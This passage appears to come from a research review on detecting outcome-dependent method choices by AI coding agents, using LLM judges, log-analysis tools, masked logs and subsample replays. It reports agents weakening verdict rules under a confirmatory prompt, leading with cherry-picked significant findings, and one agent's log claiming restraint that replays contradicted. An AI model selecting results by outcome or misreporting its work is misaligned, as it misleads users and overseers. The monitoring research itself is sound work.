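The scripts searched the saved code, score sheets, changelogs and evaluation reports, but not the transcripts. One script looked for validation on too few cases, missing error measures, placeholder files in place of working models, and claimed scores that differed from recalculated ones. It attached the evidence to each finding and labelled it certain, strong or indicative.

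Consistent output can still be wrong or incomplete. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a set of scripts for the same general purpose. One set produced 104 findings and the other 130, and the counts by category differed much more than the totals. The first set found 34 problems with evaluation and 10 with physical validity, while the second found 78 and 1. Islam and colleagues point out that the two sets searched for different problems, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement about the same cases. But it shows how much the findings depend on which problems each model wrote its scripts to find.

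Some of the problems could have been outcome-dependent choices. In the task on merging black holes, Claude Opus 4.7 validated its model on 20 of 200 cases and GPT-5.4 Mini on 64. Other agents replaced the required error measure. Either change can make a score look better, but the work records don't show whether the agent made it after seeing a bad score.

Another script searched the changelogs for 21 phrase patterns that report a negative result. It found no matches for nine of the 13 agents that passed the basic checks, although some of their changelogs ran to thousands of words. Each task required at least 20 modelling approaches, so some results must have been disappointing. The agents didn't necessarily hide them, because the score sheets list results for the separate approaches, and an agent may have described a failure in words that the patterns don't cover.

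The score sheets also contain some evidence against one form of outcome-dependence, in which an agent keeps trying approaches until it likes the score. Of 87 sheets, 32 ended at exactly 20 approaches, the required minimum, and 69 had between 20 and 24. An agent waiting for a good score would stop at less regular points, and its best attempt would tend to come late. But the median correlation between an approach's position in the sequence and its reported error was zero. The agents seem mostly to have stopped because they had met the required minimum.

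### When the verdict changes and the estimates don't

An auditor who examines only the regressions can miss the most important decision. In the experiment in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, an instruction to favour the hypothesis changed one agent's conclusions but hardly affected its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and classifies the verdict rules in the agents' plans and conclusions.

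The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using international surveys about six policy areas, including jobs, health care and housing. Each agent had to write a plan without running any analyses, then carry it out and choose one of three verdicts: "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". The instructions told agents to specify the countries, controls, models and sensitivity checks, but didn't ask for a rule for choosing the verdict, so an agent could leave one out and still follow the instructions.

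Each agent completed 20 runs with an ordinary prompt and 20 with the instruction to favour the hypothesis (the confirmatory prompt). A significantly negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, ordinary | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, ordinary | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs declaring support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
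| Plans with an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Runs with an either-or rule | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The paper gives the number of ordinary Claude Code plans with a rule as 11 in one place and 12 in another. The table uses 11 because that count comes from the same hand-checked classification as the other rule counts.

The small rise in Claude Code's supportive estimates could be due to chance, but the shift in its verdicts was too large for that. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to plans that omitted a verdict rule. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Code often wrote demanding rules, such as requiring significant negative estimates for at least four of the six policy areas. Six runs under that prompt had a rule that counted policy areas, compared with two under the confirmatory prompt. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory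 plans with no explicit rule led to a verdict of support, compared with 2 of 9 under the ordinary prompt.

The paper's counts suggest that omitted rules explain only a small part of the change. Under the ordinary prompt, both support verdicts came from plans without a rule, so none of the 11 plans with a rule led to support. Under the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs ended in support, and at most 12 of them lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 plans with a rule must have led to support. If the prompt had raised the number of plans without a rule from 9 to 12 and changed nothing else, there would have been about 3 support verdicts instead of 18.

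A better clue is whether the agent used its rule. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 plans contained a rule but only 2 conclusions quoted one, so in at least 6 runs Claude Code wrote a rule and didn't quote it when announcing the verdict. An auditor can look for this by comparing the plan with the conclusion and applying the planned rule to the reported estimates.

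Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code openly weakened a criterion in only three confirmatory runs. In Run 6, it introduced a new rule after it had the estimates, and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates had the expected sign. Those estimates came from overlapping survey data, so a chance pattern could easily have pushed most of them in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than getting at least 16 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time. In Run 10, Claude Code wrote that "the conclusion is sensitive to the choice of summary statistic" and then chose the looser criterion over the non-significant test specified in its own plan. The third was Run 4, which used a p-value of 0.10.

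A weak rule in the plan is harder to interpret. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, describes a run in which the prompt had told Claude Code to believe the hypothesis. To declare support, the plan required only a significant result for a combined policy score and the expected sign for four policy areas. Claude Code declared support at p = 0.050. The ordinary run with the same number had a much stricter rule, which this result would have failed. But the two runs were independent, so the agent didn't relax a rule it had already written. It also wrote the weaker rule before it had any estimates. This suggests that the prompt influenced the plan, not that the agent chose the rule based on the result.

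Codex used more either-or rules under the confirmatory prompt. The study measured immigration as both a stock (the share of residents born abroad) and a flow (the rate at which migrants arrive), and an either-or rule declares support if the estimate for either measure is significantly negative. If immigration has no effect, each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being significantly negative, and with two independent estimates the chance of wrongly declaring support rises to 4.9%. No Codex run lowered its significance threshold, so a reader who checked only the threshold would have missed this increase. Five confirmatory runs had an either-or rule but only three plans had an explicit verdict rule, so at least two of the either-or rules were not explicit in the plan and may have appeared only after the estimates.

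The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis also fell, from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the instruction didn't steer Codex's specifications. But Codex could equally have been following the instruction by avoiding specifications that contradict the hypothesis. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may also be due to chance.

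Comparing the plan with the results can also reveal extra or missing analyses. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Code planned an average of 20.3 models per run and delivered 52.9, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex planned an average of 18.6 and delivered 17.9, but its runs ranged from 2 models (in three runs) to 58. Twenty human teams planned an average of 9.8 models and delivered roughly 16.

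Part of Claude Code's surplus comes from how Alizadeh and colleagues counted planned models, so the surplus overstates how much it searched. They multiplied the policy outcomes in the plan by the immigration measures, which leaves out the planned sensitivity checks. 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out each time, which can add a dozen or more models. The three shortest Codex runs deserve a closer look, since every Codex plan implied at least 14 models. The delivered count comes from the results table that each agent submitted, so it can't show whether those runs never fitted the other models or fitted them and left them out. To find out, the auditor has to check the commands in the log.

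## How well do automated classifiers find it?

A team with thousands of logs needs a program to pick out the ones worth reading. Most transcript classifiers are language models, called judges, that label logs according to written criteria. In a test on post hoc selection of results, a closely related fault, a judge with the full logs and code caught two thirds of the bad cases and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones.

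### Building a transcript classifier

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe current practice at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations that test AI models. They caution that much of this practice is based on informal experience rather than systematic comparisons.

The designer first decides whether the judge will label a whole run, a single message or something in between. A label for a whole run doesn't show which choice was at fault, so a single decision is usually the better unit for method choices. But the judge still needs everything the agent had seen when it made the decision. In the longer street lamp log, a window that showed only the exclusion of Town 17 would leave out the p-value of 0.09 that came just before it.

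Next come the written criteria, or rubric. "Did the agent p-hack?" is too vague for a judge to apply consistently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, suggest starting from a general question, reading example logs to see what confuses matters, and narrowing the question to necessary and sufficient conditions. For method choices, this might lead to a label of "unsupported switch" when all of these hold:

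- the software had already printed an estimate from one method;
- the agent then moved to another method and reported that one;
- no diagnostic the agent had run by then favoured the new method.

These conditions are narrower than outcome-dependence because they concern only what the agent did on the data it had. The rubric should also include examples that do and don't fit the label. Dubois and colleagues found that judges sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so the prompt has to mark clearly where the log begins and ends.

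Kirgis and colleagues point out that the judge can't recognise a forbidden shortcut without the agent's full instructions. To assess method choices, it should have the user's request, any written plan, every command with its output, and the final report.

Judges sometimes report things that aren't in the log. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise asking for an explanation before the label and requiring the judge to cite the relevant passage. If the judge must quote the passage exactly, a simple program can check that the quote appears in the log.

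Finally, people label a sample of logs to check the judge's accuracy. They should not know the judge's labels or what the researchers hope to find. The sample must include logs the judge didn't flag, so that people can find cases it missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should, where possible, exclude logs the designers used to refine the rubric. A new judge model needs a new validation, even with the same rubric.

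A classifier built this way can work extremely well on an easy target. When Dubois and colleagues tried to detect agents refusing cybersecurity tasks, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently. A language model achieved an F1 score of 0.998 (1 is perfect) when validated on 400 samples.

That result is weak evidence of how well classifiers detect outcome-dependent method choices. Refusals are usually visible in the log, and Dubois and colleagues considered them objective enough for one researcher to label. A human labeller can't see whether a method choice depended on the answer, so a judge could agree perfectly with the human labels and repeat all their mistakes. Dubois and colleagues also note that classifiers look promising for detecting explicit signs of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), as opposed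 to subtle ones.

### A classifier for post hoc selection

Luo and colleagues built judges to detect four faults in the work of two systems that carry out machine-learning research. The faults were post hoc selection, choosing unsuitable benchmarks, misusing performance measures, and data leakage, in which test data get into training. For each fault they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The judges used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered yes or no and gave its evidence. In one condition the model received the task description, the criteria and the finished paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code.

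| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

When the judge saw only the paper, a flag for post hoc selection was very weak evidence, because it flagged 32% of the bad projects and 25% of the sound ones. Adding the logs and code raised the share of bad projects it flagged to 67% but did not reduce false alarms, which were 27%. Each rate comes from only 100 projects, so the plausible range is 57% to 75% for the 67% figure and 19% to 36% for the 27% figure.

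For data leakage, by contrast, the logs and code cut false alarms from 56% to 22%. A likely reason is that code can rule out leakage by showing that the project kept its test data separate. Post hoc selection is harder to rule out, since honest researchers also try things and discard them.

The balanced sets make the judge look more useful than it would be in practice. Of its 94 flags for post hoc selection, 67 (71%) were correct, but that share would be lower in a collection where fewer projects had the fault.

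Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand, because natural cases of data leakage and misused measures were scarce. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. A planted fault is probably easier to find than one that arises gradually over a long run, so the detection rates for those two faults may be too high.

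Luo and colleagues report that the logs and code improved accuracy for every fault, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. Their accuracy figures for post hoc selection imply that the judge classified 107 of the 200 projects correctly without the logs and 140 with them. For those counts, Fisher's exact test, which they say they used, gives a p-value of about 0.001. That is weaker than reported but still good evidence that the extra material helped. The printed prompt for post hoc selection also oddly ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the judge received the question, the question could have lowered its accuracy.

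The criteria themselves would not transfer well to a study like the street lamp one. They tell the judge to look for:

- a test score well above the training and validation scores;
- no good explanation for that gap;
- a report that leaves out or plays down the poor scores;
- several runs in the log, of which only the one with the best test score appears in the report.

A regression on 320 observations usually has no separate test data, so the judge would have no gap to find and would have to rely on what the report omits. But an agent that switched because of the density check may also omit its first regression, and the judge would then flag a sound choice.

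### What general log-analysis tools have measured

Several tools let users define the behaviour they want to find. Their developers and users have mostly measured precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision matters to anyone who has to read the flagged logs, but it doesn't measure how many cases the tools missed.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, to search agents' logs with GPT-5 as the judge. They then checked some of the flagged runs by hand:

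| Task | Behaviour flagged | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching the web | Violating an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| Reproducing published research | Checking results before reporting | 31 | 1.00 |
| Airline customer service | Violating an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure misses, because the logs were long and false alarms are much easier to verify. The perfect score is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 31 flags. If a tenth of all such flags were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no errors about 4% of the time.

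These behaviours are also more concrete than a motive. The test in the airline rubric, for instance, was whether the agent's last command used the right tool with a wrong detail, such as an incorrect charge. Docent also found that when GPT-5 couldn't get a paper's code to run, it sometimes calculated the values from the data by a method other than the one specified. A classifier for outcome-dependent choices would have to distinguish this from a switch after an unwelcome estimate, since in both cases the agent abandons one method and reports another.

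*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into separate rules. Judges then compare the agent's log with those rules. For an airline agent, the tool extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 flags by hand and found no false ones. But even if a fifth of all flags were false, a sample of 13 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time. The team also checked only two cases that the tool had passed.

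Low scores on the rules about written output predicted task failure with an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. A cutoff of 65 out of 100 flagged 48% of the failed runs. That figure is a detection rate for failed tasks, not for broken rules, and an agent can break rules and still succeed. Of 58 fully successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 contained at least one violation.

This approach could help with method choices when there is a written plan, because a judge can check a rule such as "Add fixed effects if lamps and density are correlated." AgentPex also handles forbidden sequences of commands, so it could in principle enforce a rule against changing the sample after fitting the main model. But it extracts only explicitly stated rules, so a bare request to find out whether lighting makes people feel safer would give it almost nothing to check.

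Checking a log costs about two cents, so a team could easily check them all, but the number of flags is a problem. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Sharma and colleagues warn that people will stop paying attention if such trivial violations are flagged alongside serious ones.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a whole collection of logs. Some of its agents read a sample and propose patterns, and others test each proposal on every log. The system then reports how often each pattern occurs and cites logs as evidence.

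Manglik and colleagues checked those citations on two sets of tasks and found that all 951 cited logs existed. But only 62.0% of the quotations from the spreadsheet tasks and 41.2% of those from the academic questions matched the logs word for word. The rest may be fair paraphrases, but a program can't confirm that, which is a good reason to require exact copying. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 rated about 82% of the findings from the Insights Generator and its competitors as fully supported by the cited logs. That check wasn't independent, because those systems ran on Claude Opus 4.6 too.

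One finding was that 84% of the wrong answers that used Python (94 of 112) came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The records confirmed the total of 112, but the count of 94 depended on a language model's reading. A claim that agents made result-driven switches in 30% of runs would have the same weakness, because anyone could count the runs, but identifying the switches would require interpretation.

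### Why judges make mistakes

A judge can assess only what the log contains. Kirgis and colleagues stress the importance of the agent's reasoning, because its intentions often appear there before they affect its actions. Error rates measured on logs with full reasoning may therefore not hold for logs in which the provider has replaced the reasoning with a summary.

Long logs are a separate problem because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of length on classifiers as an open question and recommend splitting logs into pieces. This works well for something like a refusal, but a method switch is harder to detect this way because the estimate that prompted it may be hundreds of messages earlier. As a compromise, a program could extract every estimate, diagnostic and change of specification in order, so that the judge reads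 only this shorter record.

Judges can also give too much credit to a persuasive text. Manglik and colleagues removed the unsupported findings from several of their system's reports and asked judges to compare each edited report with the original. The judges preferred the original in 13 of 16 rounds, apparently because it contained more findings. Dubois and colleagues warn of a similar preference for longer outputs. These results concern reports and answers, not justifications for a method, but an agent that gives three weak reasons for dropping Town 17 could plausibly fare better than one that gives only one.

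A judge may also share the agent's habits. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In Gao and Xiao's study, all 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency the same way. A judge with the same habit might treat that measure as the only sensible one and not notice that the agent had made a choice.

Using judges from different companies helps, but agreement between them doesn't prove they are right. On one of the Docent rubrics, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Manglik and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order on two of three sets of tasks, but the same judges preferred reports with unsupported findings.

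Human labels aren't always reliable either. In a study by Manglik and colleagues, 12 experts rated 23 findings, and their agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average ratings were more reliable than any one expert's. Validation should therefore use several labellers for a question as open to interpretation as an agent's motive.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to do a task may still be good at reading a log for one specific behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that using language models to check language models only moves the problem up a level. Their argument is convincing for a question such as "Did the agent run a density check before adding fixed effects?" It is less convincing for "Did the negative slope cause the switch?", because answering that requires an inference about the agent as well as careful reading.

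### Hiding the answers from one judge

A design better suited to outcome-dependent choices would use two judges and ask both the same question about each switch: do the diagnostics the agent had run by then justify the new method? One would see the complete log, and the other would see a copy with the answers masked. Systematic differences between their ratings should then come from the answers. The procedure could run as follows:

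1. A program replaces every estimate, p-value and confidence interval with a placeholder.
2. A language model removes other clues to the answers, such as "unexpected sign", the conclusions of the report, and the user's remark that lighting ought to help.
3. Diagnostics that don't use the answer stay in the log, including the correlation between lamps and population density.
4. Each judge rates every switch several times, to average out random variation, and quotes the passages it relied on.
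5. A person examines the switches on which the judges disagree.

| Answers hidden | Answers visible | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | Justified | The diagnostics support the new method |
| Not justified | Justified | The answer makes the switch look more reasonable |
| Justified | Not justified | The judge distrusts the switch because it gave a welcome answer |
| Not justified | Not justified | The agent was careless, or it wanted a different answer |

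In the Town 17 example, the judge without access to the results sees that the agent drew one plot, called the town an outlier without giving a criterion, and refitted the model. It should rate the exclusion as unjustified. The other judge also sees that the estimate rose from 0.9 to 1.1 and the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.04. It might accept the agent's claim that the new result is "more reliable", or it might recognise the exclusion as a search for significance. If it accepts the claim, the disagreement flags the decision for a person to review. That person should also read the cases where both judges find the switch unjustified, and a random sample of the rest.

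Kirgis and colleagues used a simpler form of masking to look for flawed questions in a customer-service benchmark. Their judges saw the agent's log, its answer and the official solution, but not whether the benchmark had marked the answer correct. The judges then decided whether the answer should have been marked correct. The team checked all 50 questions by hand and found faults in 25. Hiding the benchmark's mark kept the judges from deferring to it, though they could still compare the answer with the official solution.

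Masking results would be harder for method choices, because the rest of the log can reveal what was hidden. If agents mostly switch methods after unwelcome results, a switch suggests that the first result was unwelcome. To measure this leakage, one could ask the judge to guess the sign of the first estimate from the masked log, and ask another model to guess it from the task description alone. If the judge guesses better, the masked log still contains information about the result.

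Masking can also hide a good reason for a switch. Suppose the first regression implied that one extra lamp per kilometre raises the safety score by 500 points on a 100-point scale. A competent analyst would look for a coding error, but a judge with the masked log would see no reason to. Some diagnostics also can't be shown without revealing something about the estimates. The Hausman test compares the two estimates, so hiding everything it reveals about them would mean hiding the test.

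The threshold for a flag should depend on the team's purpose. Kirgis and colleagues explain that a search for rare, serious incidents should above all avoid misses, since people can discard the false alarms. To estimate how often agents make unsupported switches, the team needs to know the rates of both misses and false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 27% of sound runs would make unsupported switches look common even if there were none.

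Even with perfect masking, the design would test only whether the diagnostics support a switch. Both judges would approve a genuine density check even if the agent ran it only because the slope was negative. When the diagnostic rule and the sign rule produce identical logs, a consistent classifier must either miss the outcome-dependent choice or flag the sound one.

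## Does rerunning the agent on changed data settle the matter?

Anyone who has the prompt, the files and the same model can rerun the agent on data altered to give a different answer and see whether its choice of method changes too, which can't be done by reading a log.

### Swapping the scores

The simplest intervention is to edit the results directly. Luo and colleagues did this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two machine-learning research systems whose experiment selection they had examined. They took 20 research projects for each system and picked five candidate experiments from each project's log. The training, validation and test scores all ranked the five in the same order. They then made a second version of each set by reversing the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training score had the worst test score, and left the training and validation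 scores unchanged.

Each system's scoring mechanism chose among the five candidates ten times per project, which gave 200 trials with the original test scores and 200 with the swapped ones.

| Candidate chosen | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-trained | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Second | 8% | 1% | 8% | 20.5% |
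| Third | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| Worst-trained | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Only the test scores differed between the two versions, so they must have caused the shift. The log of an ordinary project could not have shown this, because the best-trained candidate in such a project usually also has the best test score.

The 49% does not estimate how often test scores are decisive in practice. The swap was large and produced strange candidates, since a model that fits its training data badly but does very well on the test data has probably benefited from an error. The experiment also covered only the scoring step, not whole runs.

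Editing scores works when a system reads them from a record. An agent that computes its own estimates has to be rerun on changed data, such as the reversed safety scores in the street lamp example. But reversing the scores also reverses any skew in their distribution, so an agent that takes logarithms of skewed variables might change its method for a legitimate reason.

### Replaying the agent on subsamples

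Gunsilius and colleagues avoid artificial edits by using the variation that chance provides. Any random part of a dataset gives a slightly different estimate and p-value, so some parts make the agent's chosen analysis look better than others. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data once and saves the code for its chosen analysis. A follow-up prompt asks it to state its statistical model and null hypothesis without revising anything.
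2. A program draws random subsamples. For the street lamps it might draw 14 of the 40 towns and keep all eight years for each, because a town's scores in different years aren't independent.
3. The program runs the saved code on every subsample. A subsample is favourable if the p-value is no higher than the original one, and unfavourable otherwise.
4. A fresh copy of the agent receives one subsample with the original prompt and does the whole analysis from the beginning.
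5. The fresh copy states its own model and null hypothesis. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two match.
6. After many replays, the researcher compares how often the agent chose the original analysis on favourable and on unfavourable subsamples.

The subsamples have to look like genuine data. Gunsilius and colleagues draw without replacement because the usual bootstrap would duplicate some rows, and their agents often reacted to odd features of the data. In early trials, the codebook gave the wrong sample size and agents spent part of the run trying to reconcile the figures, so the program now updates those numbers.

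### From reselection rates to a corrected p-value

Call the chosen analysis q, its p-value on the full data u, and the agent's choice Q. If there is no effect and the test is valid, Pr(p ≤ u) equals u, so the earlier formula from Bayes' rule becomes

Pr(p ≤ u | Q = q) = u × Pr(Q = q | p ≤ u) / Pr(Q = q) = u × λ(u),

where λ(u) is the selection multiplier. The multiplier compares how often the agent picks q when q looks at least this favourable with how often it picks q overall. The product u × λ(u) is the chance of a p-value this small among no-effect datasets on which the agent reports q. A p-value for a selected analysis ought to measure exactly this, which is why multiplying by λ(u) corrects the test.

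The replays supply the two rates needed to estimate it. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent reselects q, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones. With no effect, a fraction u of datasets is favourable, so the overall rate is u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀ and

λ(u) = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

Suppose the street lamp agent reports its fixed-effects regression with p = 0.02, and replays give a multiplier of 2.42. Imagine 100,000 datasets in which lamps have no effect, and an agent that reports this regression on 10,000 of them. The regression gives p ≤ 0.02 in 2,000 of the 100,000. If the agent's choice did not depend on the p-value, it would report the regression on a tenth of those 2,000, or 200. With a multiplier of 2.42, it reports the regression on 484. So 484 of the 10,000 reported regressions have p ≤ 0.02, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0484, just under the usual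 limit of 0.05.

The multiplier has to be estimated at the p-value the agent reported, because it can vary with the threshold. The corrected p-value can't exceed 1, so the multiplier can't exceed 1/u, which is 50 in this example.

### Simulations with no true effects

Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the correction on an artificial chooser whose rule they knew. It had six independent tests and reported the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. This rule has a false-positive rate of about 22%. With 100 replays in each group, the correction lowered the rate to 4.2% and led to the same conclusion as the exact correction in 98% of 400 datasets.

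They then gave agents data from an invented trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on anything. In the prompt, they asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and invited it to compare outcomes and groups of participants.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 |
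| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 |

The individual tests were sound, and the false positives came from the choice among them. The team took the programs that GPT-6-Luna had saved in a companion experiment and ran them on fresh data with no effect. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

GPT-6-Luna reselected its original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones, and the median multiplier was 19. After correction, 5 of the 99 findings were still significant, close to the 5% expected from a valid test. The count was this low partly because the procedure treats an analysis as not significant if it never reappears in any replay, which happened for 19 of the 99.

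An agent might behave unusually on an invented trial, so the team repeated the test on real data from three published studies, about a workplace wellness programme, financial information for working mothers, and ethical shopping. They assigned the treatment at random after the data had been collected, so it couldn't have had any effect. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97.1% of 102 datasets, and 5.9% remained significant after correction.

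The correction also removes some real findings. When the job programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of datasets, while the corrected test gave a significant result in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Part of the gap arises because the agent sometimes led with an outcome that the programme hadn't changed.

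### Minimum wages

The team gave the agent data from Card and Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that New Jersey's higher minimum wage had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The team then ran about 3,000 replays for each of four agents on subsamples of 150 of the 410 restaurants. In the table, the brackets contain each multiplier's one-sided 95% lower bound.

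| Agent | Reselected, favourable | Reselected, unfavourable | Multiplier | Original p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 (1.43) | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 (1.57) | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 (1.68) | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The corrected values all lie near 0.05, and the upper bound for GPT-6-Luna's is 0.052, so the replays leave the finding on the borderline.

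Gunsilius and colleagues also classified the steps in GPT-6-Luna's replay logs. They found that 94% of the agents inspected the data in the first tenth of the run, 97.9% ran an analysis before writing any script file, and 23.5% edited the script for their final analysis after starting the report. These figures show that the agents had the opportunity to choose methods based on results, but not that they did so, because an agent that looked at every result and ignored them all could leave the same pattern.

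The team's comparison of the agents' choices with statistical significance is more informative. They reran each replay's final regression with the other measures of employment, and with or without controls for the restaurant chain. Agents chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it didn't, and in one case 12.6 times as often.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity. In its original run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", and it declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97.1% of its replays. An auditor counting warning signs in that log would have found about 30 looks at the data, yet the choice didn't follow the p-value. Claude named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of replays, so it might have remembered the published specification, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier,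 which rose to 1.01. The same model led with a false positive in 74 of 100 job-programme datasets, so its restraint evidently depends on the task.

### When the log claimed restraint

GPT-6-Luna similarly claimed in its immigration log that its further regressions were a breadth check and not driven by results, but in this case the replays contradicted the claim. The user was a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted "the most compelling finding" for a policy discussion. The agent reported that a 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points less support for helping the unemployed on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

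The team reran the agent on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The multiplier was 2.42, and the corrected p-value was 0.0299. The finding remained significant after correction, since even the upper bound for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

The agent had chosen a result its user would not have welcomed. It led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns on the full data, and in 11 of 20 when the user instead worked for lower immigration. It apparently favoured clear evidence over the user's position. An auditor looking only for results that pleased the user would have missed this selection.

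### The agents' own corrections

The agents' unprompted corrections for multiple tests gave very different results from the replays. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni's. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replays raised it only to 0.053.

The count of 26 depended partly on the data. On the subsamples, the same agent counted from 6 to 194 tests. In between 25% and 36% of its replays, the agent chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so the list was too short to cover everything it might have reported. But a complete list would be useless, because the replays produced 129 distinct analyses and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1.

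Correcting for the number of tests treats every analysis on the list alike. But an agent may report one analysis whatever its p-value and another only when it is significant, and the second needs a much larger correction. The selection multiplier measures this difference.

The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the job-programme data, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant lead findings, and the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But none of them returned the corrected value as the p-value of its chosen finding, and they gave it in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of those findings, depending on the agent.

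Such corrections can also discard real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same true effect in 49 datasets, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Thirty of the 49 findings stayed significant under the agent's own choices. Gunsilius and colleagues instead compared each p-value with those from no-effect runs that had reported the same analysis, and 39 findings stayed significant.

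### What a multiplier above one proves

A multiplier clearly above one is good evidence that the agent's choice and the p-value are related. It doesn't prove that the agent consulted the p-value, because a diagnostic can be related to both.

Suppose that, in the difference-in-differences version of the street lamp study, lamps have no effect and safety scores in the lit and unlit towns follow the same trend. The agent checks whether the two groups drifted apart before the lamps arrived. If they seem to have, it assumes the drift would have continued and subtracts it from the estimated effect. The agent chooses its method before it estimates the lamps' effect. But when chance produces a large apparent drift, the agent makes the adjustment, which tends to push the estimate away from zero and lower its p-value. The agent therefore reports the adjusted analysis more often when that analysis gives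 a low p-value.

The resulting multiplier can be large even when the agent's choice depends entirely on the diagnostic. Suppose the unadjusted estimate and the projected drift are independent and equally precise, and the agent adjusts whenever the drift is significant at the 5% level. The adjusted analysis would be a valid test if the agent always used it, but it gives a false positive on about 34% of the datasets where the agent does use it. The multiplier at 0.05 is therefore 0.34/0.05, or nearly 7.

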